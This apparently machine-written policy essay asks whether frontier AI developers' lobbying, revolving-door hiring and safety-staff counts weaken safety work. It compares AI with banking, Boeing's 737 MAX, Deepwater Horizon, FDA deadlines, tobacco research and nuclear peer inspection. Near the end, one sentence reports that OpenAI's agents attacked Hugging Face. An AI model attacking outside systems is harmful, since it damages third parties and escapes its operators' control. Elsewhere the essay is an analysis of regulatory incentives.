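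Like other rules that bind every frontier developer, a minimum share for safety would let companies spend more on it without falling behind less careful rivals. The required spending would also grow with the industry, whereas a fixed sum of $500 million might be demanding one year and trivial two years later.

The main objection to a quota is that it rewards spending instead of results. A developer short of its target in December could run an expensive, useless experiment until the year ended. It could also relabel capability research as safety research. A strict definition of safety research would make that harder, but it might discourage projects that improve both safety and capability, which may include some of the most useful safety research. Safety teams may also be unable to spend one-third well at first, particularly if experienced researchers are scarce.

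A company could also meet the quota and still release a dangerous model. A quota would therefore work better alongside tests that a model must pass before release. It would ensure that someone has the computing to find problems the tests don't cover. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed reserving computing for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents. The company has not committed to a number for either.

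## Whether policy and government work draws skilled people from safety

A developer with plenty of money can hire lobbyists without cutting its safety budget, but training more people who understand how advanced models fail takes time. Political activity could therefore hinder safety work more by taking up these people's time than by reducing its funding.

### The theory that talent follows rewards

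Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, argued that every society has inventive people who want wealth and status, and that the rewards a society offers influence whether they build useful things or compete for rents. In ancient Rome, people of rank could respectably get rich from land, moneylending or public office, but not from trade or industry. Roman writers told of a man who invented unbreakable glass and showed it to the emperor Tiberius in hope of a reward. In the story, Tiberius had him beheaded for fear that the glass would make gold worthless. The story may be untrue, but it fits the theory because the inventor sought his fortune from the emperor rather than from customers or investors. Baumol accepted that such examples are not conclusive.

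In 1991, the economists Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny compared the shares of students studying engineering and law in 1970 with economic growth from 1970 to 1985 in 91 countries. They used the engineering share as a rough measure of talent going into production, and the law share as a rough measure of talent going into rent-seeking.

Growth was about 0.5 percentage points a year faster where engineering's share was 10 percentage points higher, and about 0.3 points slower where law's share was 10 points higher, though the estimate for law was not statistically significant. Both estimates were at least twice as large among the 55 countries with more than 10,000 students, but the one for law was still not significant.

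These results don't show that engineers caused the growth. A country may train more engineers because it expects to industrialise. Countries with many engineering students also invested more and had more children in primary school. When the economists allowed for such differences, neither subject had a clear effect across all 91 countries. In the 55-country group, law had a significant negative effect and the effect of engineering shrank by more than half. The economists acknowledged that they didn't know what ultimately caused these patterns. Law is also a crude measure of rent-seeking, since lawyers enforce contracts that productive companies depend on.

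### Who could do either job

The theory matters most when the same person could do either job. A former Senate aide who joins OpenAI's lobbying team probably would not have studied how models deceive people. Baumol himself noted that when rewards change, some people drop out and others with different talents take their place.

The group of people whom safety work could lose to politics is much smaller. Some are researchers who move into policy jobs. Others stay in technical jobs but spend time preparing testimony and demonstrations, or adapting models for government customers. Demand for their help has probably grown. Craig Albright, a software industry lobbyist, said in Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) that demand for education about AI had "shot through the roof".

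Even within this group, the loss may be smaller than it looks. In Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's model, the people with the least advantage in their field are the first to leave it. A researcher who moves to a policy team may be an average experimenter but unusually good at explaining things to legislators.

### Counting lobbyists and safety staff

Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists in federal filings working for Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026. The total rose to 324 in the second quarter, according to its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) searched filings for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "data centers" and found that 3,570 lobbyists,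 about a quarter of all those registered, had worked on such issues at least once in 2025, for clients in almost every industry.

Developers don't publish comparable figures for safety staff. The columnist Parmy Olson asked several developers for their figures, but they declined. Olson then turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Of those 373, 119 worked at Anthropic.

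Glass.ai may have overcounted by including temporary fellows and people who had taken part in bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws. It may also have undercounted, because a search of public profiles will miss engineers whose job titles don't mention safety. Anthropic told Olson that the count "materially understates" its safety staff, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, but neither Anthropic nor the other companies offered a better one.

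These counts don't show that AI companies employ almost as many lobbyists as safety researchers. The lobbying count includes Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which the safety count leaves out, and Alphabet and Meta account for roughly half of the 307 lobbyists. Many of the lobbyists also work on taxes, copyright or children's safety. People can qualify as lobbyists by spending 20 percent of their time for a client on lobbying, so 307 people who each did the minimum would do no more lobbying than about 61 full-time staff.

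*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time staff did technical safety work in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Non-technical safety work, which includes policy, grew from 100 to 500. The author estimated the size of some technical teams from their published research, and guessed what fraction of each non-technical organisation's staff worked on AI safety. If the estimates are roughly right, policy work grew faster than technical work and may have attracted some people who would otherwise have done research, but the technical field still doubled.

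### What the revolving door sells

Most people who move between government and AI companies would never have done safety engineering, but their moves could still affect safety work by changing the rules. The size of this effect depends partly on whether companies hire former officials for their knowledge or their connections.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of lobbyists' connections from the value of their knowledge of government. When a senator leaves office, former aides who have become lobbyists lose a connection but keep their knowledge. The study followed former congressional staff at lobbying firms from 1998 to 2008 and compared those whose old boss left with those whose old boss stayed. Losing a senator reduced the revenue a lobbyist brought in by 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year for the median lobbyist. The fall was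 immediate and lasting. Lobbyists whose old boss had not sat on one of the most powerful committees suffered no clear loss.

Clients were therefore paying only partly for access, since lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue after losing the connection. Some of that remaining revenue may reflect other contacts, because Blanes i Vidal and colleagues measured only connections to a former employer.

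A more serious worry is that officials are lenient with companies that might hire them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) examined more than a million US patent applications. Many patent examiners later join the law firms that file applications. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient with other firms in the same ZIP code, where they might have hoped to work. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents granted to a future employer also received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests they were of lower quality.

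Studies of other agencies have had different results. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research on bank examiners that mostly found no evidence of capture, and a study showing that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) hire the agency's tougher lawyers. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) also reports that findings vary by agency.

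Officials who test AI models have incentives to be both lenient and strict. Overlooking a failed test might please a future employer, but finding a danger that the developer's own staff had missed would demonstrate the official's skill. Researchers could detect favouritism among patent examiners because there were many similar decisions to compare. The government has tested far too few AI models for that method to work, so it would help to have two teams test each important model separately and record where they disagree.

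### AI moves in both directions

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists 98 senior officials from the Biden administration who had gone to the AI industry by August 2026. The group searched for former officials at AI companies and checked their careers against biographies and government records. It defined the industry broadly to include chip makers, consultancies and venture capital firms, and counted board members as well as employees. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many officials went to other industries.

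Companies recruit Republicans too. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, went on to lead AI policy work at DLA Piper, a law firm whose lobbying clients include OpenAI. Neither move took a safety researcher away from a laboratory.

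In 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the government. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The department said it had decided to go in another direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

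The department appointed Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, but Axios reported in July that he had resigned after three months. The director of the center's parent agency then took over temporarily, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. A developer had given up an experienced researcher and the government had failed to keep him, which is worse for safety than a successful move in either direction.

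### What technical people add to policy

A researcher may do more for safety after leaving an AI laboratory for government. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes how CAISI's specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity worked with both companies on security. Their work can benefit several developers, whereas a company's own researchers usually help one. Their work also makes officials less dependent on what companies tell them.

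Critics outside government can also be useful. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that well-informed employees, journalists and advocates have achieved a lot for their numbers, partly because companies worry about losing staff. He points out, for example, that under Anthropic's draft bill an order to stop a dangerous model would have expired after 45 days, and the government would have had to prove its whole case again to renew it. Anthropic promised to change part of the bill after safety advocates objected. But spotting a weak clause takes at least as much legal skill as experience training models, so this is better evidence for the value of informed criticism than for moving researchers into policy.

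A safety researcher who moves to a policy job has to achieve little there to make up for the lost research labour. If a rule raised safety staffing by 1 percent at the four companies Glass.ai studied, they would employ almost four more safety staff. A researcher who left to work on that rule would, on average, replace the lost labour by raising the rule's chance of passing by about 27 percentage points. If the rule raised staffing by 10 percent, less than 3 points would be enough.

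However, a new rule can't immediately create experienced researchers. The companies might have to retrain engineers from other teams or hire from universities and nonprofits, and hiring from nonprofits would only move safety staff around. If a researcher instead helps a company defeat a good rule, the safety field loses both their own work and the work the rule would have required.

### Losses to capability research

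Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's theory predicts that able people go where they can apply their talent on the largest scale and keep much of the reward. For an AI researcher, that usually means capability research, which gets far more computing power than safety research and requires nearly the same skills. Someone who can train a model to be honest can probably train it to write better code, but might have no talent for lobbying.

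Pay also seems more likely to draw researchers towards companies than towards government. Tabakovic and Wollmann put a patent examiner's pay after two years at $75,000 to $104,000, while patent attorneys can start on as much as $160,000. In Blanes i Vidal and colleagues' study, former congressional staff each brought in about $349,000 a year for their lobbying firms, but most of them could not have taken a research job. AI developers do not appear to have published average pay for safety and capability staff, so it is unclear how much a researcher gains by moving between the two.

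According to Fortune (2025), demand for the best AI researchers far exceeds supply, and Google DeepMind reportedly bars some of its researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months. If a safety researcher sat idle for a year under such a clause, the field would lose as much working time as if 26 researchers each spent two weeks preparing testimony.

The best-known departures of safety staff have had little to do with lobbying. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, complaining that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, quit in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the same week that the company fired three safety researchers, according to Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

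Leike moved from one developer to another, so his departure didn't shrink the field. The other departures may have shrunk it, at least temporarily. But public resignations are easier to notice than quiet moves to a policy or product team. Comparing the losses properly would require companies to publish how many safety staff they had at the start of each year and where those people were working at the end. They could do this without naming anyone.

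### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars former officials from certain jobs for a set time after they leave office. US senators, for example, may not lobby their former colleagues for two years. The Nation's *Six Months After Leaving Office, Most US Senators Already Land Corporate Boards* found that within six months, more than half of one group of retiring senators had joined corporate boards or firms connected to lobbying. They could still advise clients on how to win a political campaign, as long as someone else contacted their former colleagues.

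A stricter rule could ban former officials from working for any company they had regulated. It would remove much of the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also make government jobs less attractive. Suppose an AI specialist earns $150,000 in government and could earn $450,000 at a developer. If the ban meant the specialist had to take another $150,000 job for two years after leaving, it would cost them $600,000. To make up for that over four years of service, the agency would have to double the specialist's salary.

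Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against treating their results as a case for banning officials from moving to private jobs, because a ban might deter talented people from joining the patent office. The prospect of a private job may also make examiners work harder. A ban would probably be a stronger deterrent to joining an AI testing agency, because only a few companies do similar work and a specialist's knowledge can become outdated within two years.

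A narrower rule would let former testers join a developer's safety team immediately, but bar them from representing the developer before their old agency or advising it on that agency's decisions. The agency would lose a tester, but that person could go on working on safety. Officials would still be tempted to go easy on a future employer, so they should also have to report job talks with a developer and stop working on its models while the talks continue.

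Disclosure is even less of a burden, though it prevents nothing by itself. Over five years, former SEC staff filed 789 notices of their intent to represent outside companies before the agency, some within days of leaving, according to Chicago Booth. Similar notices for AI would at least let outsiders check whether officials who went on to represent a developer had been lenient when testing its models.

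Officials who come from industry have the opposite conflict. Excluding them from decisions about their former employer is a reasonable precaution, and less wasteful than refusing to hire them. This works better for ordinary testers than for a director, who would have to stay out of decisions about one of the few frontier developers. A deputy with no ties to the company could make those decisions.

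## What other concentrated industries show

Frontier developers have lobbied on a large scale for only about three years, and they publish little about their safety work. Other industries have much longer records. Economists have compared thousands of companies with different political ties, and official inquiries have traced the causes of several famous accidents.

### Whether lobbying replaces innovation

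A company can protect its profits by improving its products or by getting help from politicians. If political help is cheap and effective, the company may put less effort into its products.

Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023), in *Connecting to Power*, studied companies' political connections in Italy, where local politicians issue many of the permits companies need and often keep ordinary jobs while in office. The researchers combined private-sector employment records from 1993 to 2014 with company accounts, patents and a register of 515,000 local politicians. They counted a company as connected in any year when it employed at least one of these politicians. In the average industry, only 4.5 percent of companies were connected, but those companies provided about a third of all jobs.

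Market leaders employed more politicians for their size than their direct competitors did, and applied for fewer patents. Akcigit and colleagues call this a "leadership paradox". Companies that employed politicians were also more likely to survive. Their workforces grew about 3 percentage points a year faster than those of comparable companies, but their productivity grew no faster.

Part of the paradox may have little to do with politics, since large companies in the United States also tend to innovate less for their size. Most companies formed their political connections through existing employees rather than by hiring politicians.

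Close elections provide a better test. Italy held 36,513 municipal elections in this period, and 2,395 of them were decided by 2 percentage points or less. The result of such a close race is almost a matter of chance, so companies that employed a politician from the winning side should have been similar, on average, to those that employed one from the losing side. After the election, the companies on the winning side grew more, but their productivity didn't grow more. This is good evidence that powerful connections help a company expand without making it more productive. The evidence that connected leaders innovate less comes from the simpler comparisons.

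Connections can also benefit the economy by helping companies deal with pointless bureaucracy. Microeconomic Insights' *Connecting to power* reports a rough estimate that this raises Italy's output by 1.2 percent. It also reports an estimate that connections reduce the present value of output by 3 percent, because they make it harder for innovative newcomers to replace established companies. Both figures depend on a model of the whole economy, so they are much less certain than the election results.

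In the United States, it was weaker companies that turned to lobbying when competition increased. *Lobbying Behind the Frontier* (Bombardini, Cutinelli-Rendina and Trebbi, 2021) followed 3,212 listed companies from 1999 to 2017 as imports from China grew. Strong American demand could have affected both imports and lobbying, so the researchers used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the effect of Chinese competition. They found that the average rise in imports increased lobbying by about 31 percent in each period of three or four years.

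Only companies below their industry's average on measures such as sales and research spending clearly lobbied more. Bombardini and colleagues think the leaders escaped competition by innovating, while the others found lobbying cheaper, but they did not test whether the leaders innovated more. The 31 percent figure depends on how they treated companies that spent nothing on lobbying. They replaced each zero with $1 before taking logarithms, so a company that went from nothing to $50,000 counts about 16 times as much as one that went from $50,000 to $100,000.

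Frontier AI developers fit neither pattern well. They lead their market, as the connected Italian companies did, but their research spending is growing very quickly.

*Lobbying, Innovation and Aggregate Productivity* (Hossein Dad and Nguyen, 2024) found that listed US companies spent about 1 percent more on research and development when they spent 10 percent more on lobbying. But this could be because a good year gives a company more money for both. To isolate the effect of lobbying, the researchers used changes in the congressional committee assignments of politicians from a company's home area. A local politician's move to a relevant committee makes lobbying more valuable, but the company doesn't control when it happens. With this method, they found that 10 percent more lobbying reduced research spending by about 8 percent.

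The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 16 percent to no effect. A politician on the right committee might also affect research directly, for example by winning the company a government contract. The effect is also surprisingly large. Companies in the sample that did both spent an average of $1.48 million on lobbying and $790 million on research, so an extra $148,000 of lobbying would reduce research by roughly $60 million. The cost of the lobbying can't explain a cut that large, so if the estimate is right, lobbying must reduce research mainly by giving companies an easier way to make money.

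Ovtchinnikov, Reza and Wu, in *Political activism and firm innovation*, reached the opposite conclusion about political contributions. Companies that gave to more politicians, or to members of the committees that oversee their industry, innovated more, and a natural experiment suggested that the contributions were a cause. They argue that political allies make future policy less uncertain, which encourages innovation. Contributions and lobbying may affect innovation differently, so both studies could be right.

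Neither study separates safety research from other research. If weaker rules led an AI developer to spend more on capabilities and less on safety, its total research spending might not change.

Pollution is a closer comparison because green technology and safety work both protect people outside the company. *Environmental lobbying, innovation, and the green transition* (Kwon, Lowry and Verardo, 2022) compares what US companies invented with what they lobbied for. Lobbying reports don't show which side a company took, so the researchers inferred it from the lobbyists' personal donations to Democrats, who tend to favour environmental rules, or Republicans, who tend to oppose them.

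Companies with green patents were as likely to lobby against environmental rules as for them. Lobbying against the rules predicted 20 to 24 percent higher toxic emissions in each of the next three years, while green patents did not predict emissions. The lobbying may not have caused the pollution, since companies with dirty factories have more reason to oppose the rules. But Republican-leaning lobbying on other subjects did not predict emissions, so the link seems to reflect more than a company's general politics. An AI developer's published safety research may likewise predict its future conduct less well than the amendments it requests in private.

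### Banks and the 2008 financial crisis

Careful lending is a bank's equivalent of safety work. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) matched US lenders' lobbying reports with their mortgage lending from 2000 to 2007. Lenders that lobbied more on mortgage issues made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. Their lending also grew faster, as did the share of loans they packaged and sold to investors.

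In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in areas where the lobbying lenders had expanded fastest. These lenders' shares did unusually badly when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and unusually well when the government announced a bailout. The lenders were also more likely to receive bailout money.

These are correlations, although Igan and colleagues also checked lobbying on unrelated issues, which makes it less likely that companies that lobby are just more reckless in general. Lobbying could have contributed to the crisis by blocking stricter rules. Igan and colleagues cite a newspaper report that two mortgage lenders, Ameriquest and Countrywide, spent millions of dollars from 2002 to 2006 to defeat laws against predatory lending. But a lender that already planned to make risky loans would have had the most reason to oppose such laws. A lender that expected a bailout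 might also have taken more risks and lobbied to make sure it got one. The study can't show how many bad loans a ban on lobbying would have prevented.

Influence can also weaken enforcement of existing rules. Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, found that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to start enforcement action against US banks that lobbied.

The lobbying banks were riskier and performed worse than other banks, so better management doesn't seem to explain why regulators were lenient with them. Lambert also used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between banks. The Cato Institute's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, a summary of the research, concludes that regulatory capture explains the results better than the alternatives, but accepts that some banks may have lobbied to give officials useful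 information.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The most detailed official account of how the 737 MAX passed its safety checks is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

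The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking that a new aircraft meets FAA rules. These "authorized representatives" act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them and controls their careers. The arrangement saves public money and uses engineers who know the aircraft well, but it depends on those engineers telling the FAA about problems.

Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA in certifying the 737 MAX knew about a troubling simulator test and did not report it to the agency, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In the 2012 test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. One representative asked colleagues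 whether a single failed sensor could set off MCAS, but Boeing didn't fix the weakness. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

Boeing also had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports the committee's finding that Boeing concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots.

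The committee documented the failures to report problems, but FAA employees doing the same checks might not have prevented the crashes. Boeing might have withheld the information from them too, and FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which Republican members called partisan. In January 2020, an expert panel appointed by the Transportation Department had been much more positive about delegation. However, later that year Congress passed a bipartisan law that gave the FAA more control over the people who act for it.

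Lobbying's role is easy to exaggerate. Boeing and aerospace trade groups supported a 2018 law that let manufacturers do more of their own certification, but that law can't have caused the failure, because the FAA had approved the 737 MAX in 2017. The delegation system that contributed to the failure was much older.

Boeing's lack of care also hurt the company itself, since the crashes cost it billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). In the liability model described earlier, a company spends less on safety when it expects others to bear the harm. Boeing's case suggests that a company can also spend too little because it misjudges the risk, even if an accident would be ruinously expensive for it.

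After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, FAA analysts calculated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened less than five months after the first.

An auditor chosen and paid by an AI developer would face the same conflict of interest as Boeing's representatives. Congress could reduce it by requiring auditors to report serious findings directly to the government and by barring developers from firing them for doing so.

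### The offshore oil regulator

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in US history. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which oversaw safety, also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the official inquiry's conclusion that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". If its inspectors stopped a well, the government could lose revenue that MMS was supposed to collect.

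Oil companies don't seem to have designed this arrangement. According to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, the Interior Department created MMS in 1982 after a commission found that another agency couldn't manage royalty collection.

There is better evidence of industry influence on particular rules. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported that oil companies had argued that blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency, were more reliable than the rules assumed. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, then halved how often companies had to test them. Independent studies soon raised doubts about whether the devices would work in deep water.

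But the reduced testing probably didn't cause the disaster. Later analysis found that the blowout preventer failed because the drill pipe had buckled, so the blades couldn't cut through it and seal the well. Routine pressure tests would not have revealed that danger.

The lack of a rule on testing the well's cement seal may have mattered more. Hours before the explosion, workers misread a test that should have warned them that the seal had failed. MMS had no rule requiring this test or explaining how to interpret it. A clear rule might have prevented the mistake, although nobody has shown that lobbying is why MMS didn't have one.

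According to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, the inquiry traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It also found that MMS lacked resources. ARCUS, a consortium of Arctic research organisations, notes that the agency's funding stayed the same during two decades of dramatic growth in deepwater drilling. Even an agency with no conflict of interest would have struggled to keep up.

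MMS may also have been doing what elected politicians wanted. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* connects the agency's break-up to public and political attitudes about the balance between producing oil, raising revenue and protecting the environment. If Congress and most voters wanted more drilling, a lenient regulator was partly giving them what they asked for. That would not excuse some MMS inspectors in Louisiana, who investigators found had accepted gifts such as sports tickets from oil companies. The investigators did not link those gifts to the Deepwater Horizon.

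After the explosion, the Interior Department assigned safety oversight and revenue collection to separate agencies. AI testing in the United States has a similar but weaker conflict of interest. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. The centre doesn't collect a share of developers' revenue, but a commerce secretary who wants to increase AI exports might not welcome a test result that delays a popular model.

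### Deadlines for approving medicines

Daniel Carpenter, who helped write the demanding definition of capture used earlier, has also studied what happens when regulators work under deadlines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency aims to decide on most applications by a deadline. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Critics of the law said the fees made the agency too dependent on the companies it regulated, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

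Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined the approval times of new drugs from 1950 to 2004 and found that the FDA approved many drugs just before the deadlines. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008), Carpenter says that these drugs were two to three times as likely as others to later leave the market for safety reasons. They were also two to seven times as likely to need the FDA's most serious type of warning.

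The comparison doesn't prove that haste caused the problems. Reviewers may take longest over the most doubtful drugs, so the drugs approved just before a deadline may have been riskier anyway. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reports that the FDA disputed the findings. Carpenter was cautious, telling the Harvard News Office (2008) that the rush of approvals "might lead to unintended consequences". A 2012 study by Carpenter and other co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

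Even if the deadlines harmed some patients, they were not necessarily a result of capture. Patients' groups, especially those representing people with AIDS, also wanted faster decisions. Delaying an effective drug by a year can lead to many deaths, and a study of withdrawals and warnings leaves out the people whom earlier approval saved.

AI testers would face similar pressure if a law gave them, say, 30 days to examine each model. They might find a worrying result on day 28 and have no time to investigate it. Letting testers extend the deadline if they explain why in writing would reduce this risk and still give developers some protection against open-ended delays. If a levy on developers paid for government testing, Congress should set the rate itself rather than negotiate it with the companies each time the law is renewed.

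### Research funded by tobacco companies

From the 1950s, American tobacco companies jointly funded research on smoking and health. Some of it was good science, but the companies used it to claim that the dangers of smoking were still uncertain. In a 1969 internal memo, one company described doubt as "our product".

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on passive smoking. Among reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94 percent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 percent of the others. The correlation alone can't show whether money changed the authors' minds or companies chose authors who already agreed with them. The tobacco companies' own documents are much stronger evidence of intent, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

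No documents like the tobacco industry's have come to light about AI developers, whose leaders have often publicised the dangers of their technology. If an AI company did fund research to create doubt about those dangers, outsiders might need similar documents to prove it, and the tobacco documents became public mainly because of lawsuits.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the accident turned many people against nuclear power, and the operators of other plants had reason to fear that a second accident would ruin them all. Later that year they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. No law required this, and the operators pay for it.

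INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade its performance. At an annual meeting, chief executives learn how their plants compare. The grades also affect what operators pay for insurance, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which wanted the oil industry to set up a similar body. A badly run plant therefore costs its owner money and embarrasses its chief executive long before an accident.

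Devanney, a blogger who prefers INPO to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), argues that the Price-Anderson Act gave reactor operators a reason to demand strict inspections. The law makes all operators contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers, which Devanney says effectively made them one another's insurers. But in 1979 the law limited the contribution to $5 million per reactor, a small sum compared with the cost of a plant. The fear that the public would turn against every plant was probably a stronger motive.

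Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at US plants over the following decades, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO. Peer inspection can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over several years, and both INPO and the NRC had missed it.

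INPO also had advantages that an AI equivalent would lack. Most electricity companies had regional monopolies when they created it, so they could share their mistakes without helping a competitor. The plants used similar technology. And the NRC could close a plant that ignored INPO's advice.

The oil industry shows another way self-regulation can fail. The national commission thought that the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote many of the industry's technical standards, was a poor choice to police safety because it was also the industry's main lobbyist. AI developers should avoid having one trade association both police safety and lobby for them.

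### Which of these conditions AI shares

These industries differ in how easily outsiders can detect harm, estimate risks, make companies pay, and check what companies tell them. The table roughly compares them with frontier AI.

| Industry | Harm that outsiders can see | Accident rate | Who pays | Entry | Government expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Unpaid loans, failed banks | Known for loans, not for crises | Shareholders, sometimes taxpayers | Needs a licence | Specialist examiners |
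| Aircraft | Crashes | Well known for older models | Manufacturers and airlines | Extremely expensive | Strong, but reliant on manufacturers |
| Offshore oil | Spills and deaths | Poorly known for deepwater blowouts | Oil companies, with some legal limits | Needs a lease and capital | Weak in deep water before 2010 |
| Medicines | Side effects, often hard to trace | Estimated from trials | Mainly manufacturers | Needs approval for each drug | Strong |
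| Nuclear power | Radiation leaks | Too few meltdowns to measure well | Operators jointly, up to a limit | Needs a licence | Strong, with peer inspection |
| Frontier AI | Some attacks and failures | Unknown for catastrophes | Largely untested in court | Expensive, but open models spread freely | Limited and recent |

The harm from AI is sometimes obvious, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In other cases nobody may know that AI was involved. A criminal who used a model to plan a cyberattack has no reason to admit it, and only the developer may have the records. Incident reports can help, but a developer can report only what it detects.

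A good safety record also provides less reassurance about AI than about an established aircraft. If each of 100 powerful models had a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, developers would still have about a 5 percent chance of releasing all 100 without one. So 100 safe releases can't rule out a risk of almost 3 percent per model, which would be unacceptable in aviation. The next model may also be more dangerous than the previous 100. Deepwater drilling companies had a similar problem when they moved into conditions where their earlier record was a poor guide.

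Like nuclear companies, AI developers fear one another's accidents, as Anthropic's warning to investors shows. Congress could give them more reason to care about one another's safety by making large developers share the cost of a catastrophe. If each of five developers had to pay up to $10 billion after an accident at any of them, Google would have a direct interest in xAI's safeguards. The Price-Anderson Act also caps the nuclear industry's total liability, but Congress should not copy that part, because the company responsible for an accident should remain fully liable.

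Because there are few frontier developers, peer inspection would be fairly easy to organise, but established companies could also write standards that newcomers couldn't afford to meet. Rivals might learn commercial secrets from the inspections, so independent inspectors would be better than competitors' staff. Unlike INPO, an American AI body couldn't cover the whole industry, because foreign developers could refuse to join and nobody could inspect everyone who downloads and modifies an open-weight model.

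Expert regulators are probably the hardest of these conditions to create quickly. The FAA had decades of experience and many accident investigations to learn from, yet it missed the danger of MCAS. AI regulators would need specialists, access to developers' test results, and protection from managers who wanted to overrule them for commercial reasons.
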